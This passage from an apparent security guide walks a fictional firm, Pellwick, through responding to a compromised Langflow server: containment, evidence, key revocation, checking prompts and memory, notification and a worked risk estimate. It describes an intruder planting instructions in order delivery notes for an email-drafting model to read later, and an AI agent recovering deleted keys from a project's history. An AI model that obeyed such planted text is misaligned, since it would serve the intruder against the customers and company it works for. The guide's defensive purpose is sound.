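In this example, Pellwick learns of the intruder three weeks after the upgrade, when its model supplier bills it for thousands of requests from a foreign address. Pellwick should respond in this order.

1. Contain. Disconnect the server from the internet and from the company's own network, but leave it running. Avoid using its own programs to investigate. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes malicious releases that installed a file which ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. Langflow is also a Python program, so Pellwick should examine a copy of the disk on a different machine.
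2. Preserve the records. Copy the disk, the database and the logs, and switch off automatic deletion. Ask the model supplier for its records of the key's use before it deletes them. Write down who does what and when, or the investigators will later mistake their own actions for the intruder's.
3. Establish whether entry preceded the patch. List when the server was reachable, when each flaw became public and when Pellwick closed it. Search that whole period for the signs in the Langflow row, then work outwards to other systems that the server contacted.
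4. Revoke keys. Cancel every key that the server could reach and issue new ones. If a stranger is using a key, as here, cancel it at once without waiting for the investigation. Also end existing sessions and check what the server's accounts may request, because replacing a stored password does not cancel access tokens that a cloud service has already issued.
5. Check stored prompts and memory. Compare every workflow, system prompt, tool description and prepared reply with a copy from before the earliest possible entry. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, restore it from such a copy or erase it.
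6. Notify. Tell the model supplier, the owners of any other affected systems, customers whose data the intruder could have read, and the authorities where the law requires it. Say what is known and what is still uncertain, and tell customers which scams to expect.
7. Retest. Try the original attack on an isolated copy of the rebuilt server and rerun the saved attacks on the assistant. Check that the alert for this kind of intrusion now works, since it failed to catch the intruder in May.

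Deleting a key from a file does not revoke it. In a test by the security firm GitGuardian, an AI agent searched a simulated GitHub project containing nine secrets and found eight in every run in which it investigated. It recovered one key from the project's history, although the testers had removed that key in the change right after the one that added it. Encryption on the server may not help either. According to a social media post collected by Intruder, the attacker on VulnCheck's Langflow decoy found a way to decrypt the keys stored there. Replacing an encrypted key takes so little effort that Pellwick doesn't need to find out whether the claim is true.

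Planted instructions are easy to forget because they look like ordinary text. Pellwick's redesigned email assistant has no memory where an intruder could plant them, but its drafting model reads order details. One of the stolen keys opens the order database, and if it also allows changes, the intruder could have written an instruction into an order's delivery notes. The model would read it months later, when that customer next sent an unusual question. The engineers should therefore search the database for changes made with that key, even after rebuilding the Langflow server.

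When no supplier's bill reveals an intruder, step 3 often ends without a clear answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a break-in was 50% before the search, and that a search with complete logs finds 80% of intruders. If it finds nothing, the chance that someone got in falls to about 17%. If the logs cover only half the period and the search would find 40% of intruders, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 38%. If a break-in could lose Pellwick £60,000, the remaining expected loss is about £10,000 with complete logs and £22,500 with half the logs. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy and replacing two keys might take Pellwick a day, so it should do both even if the search finds nothing.
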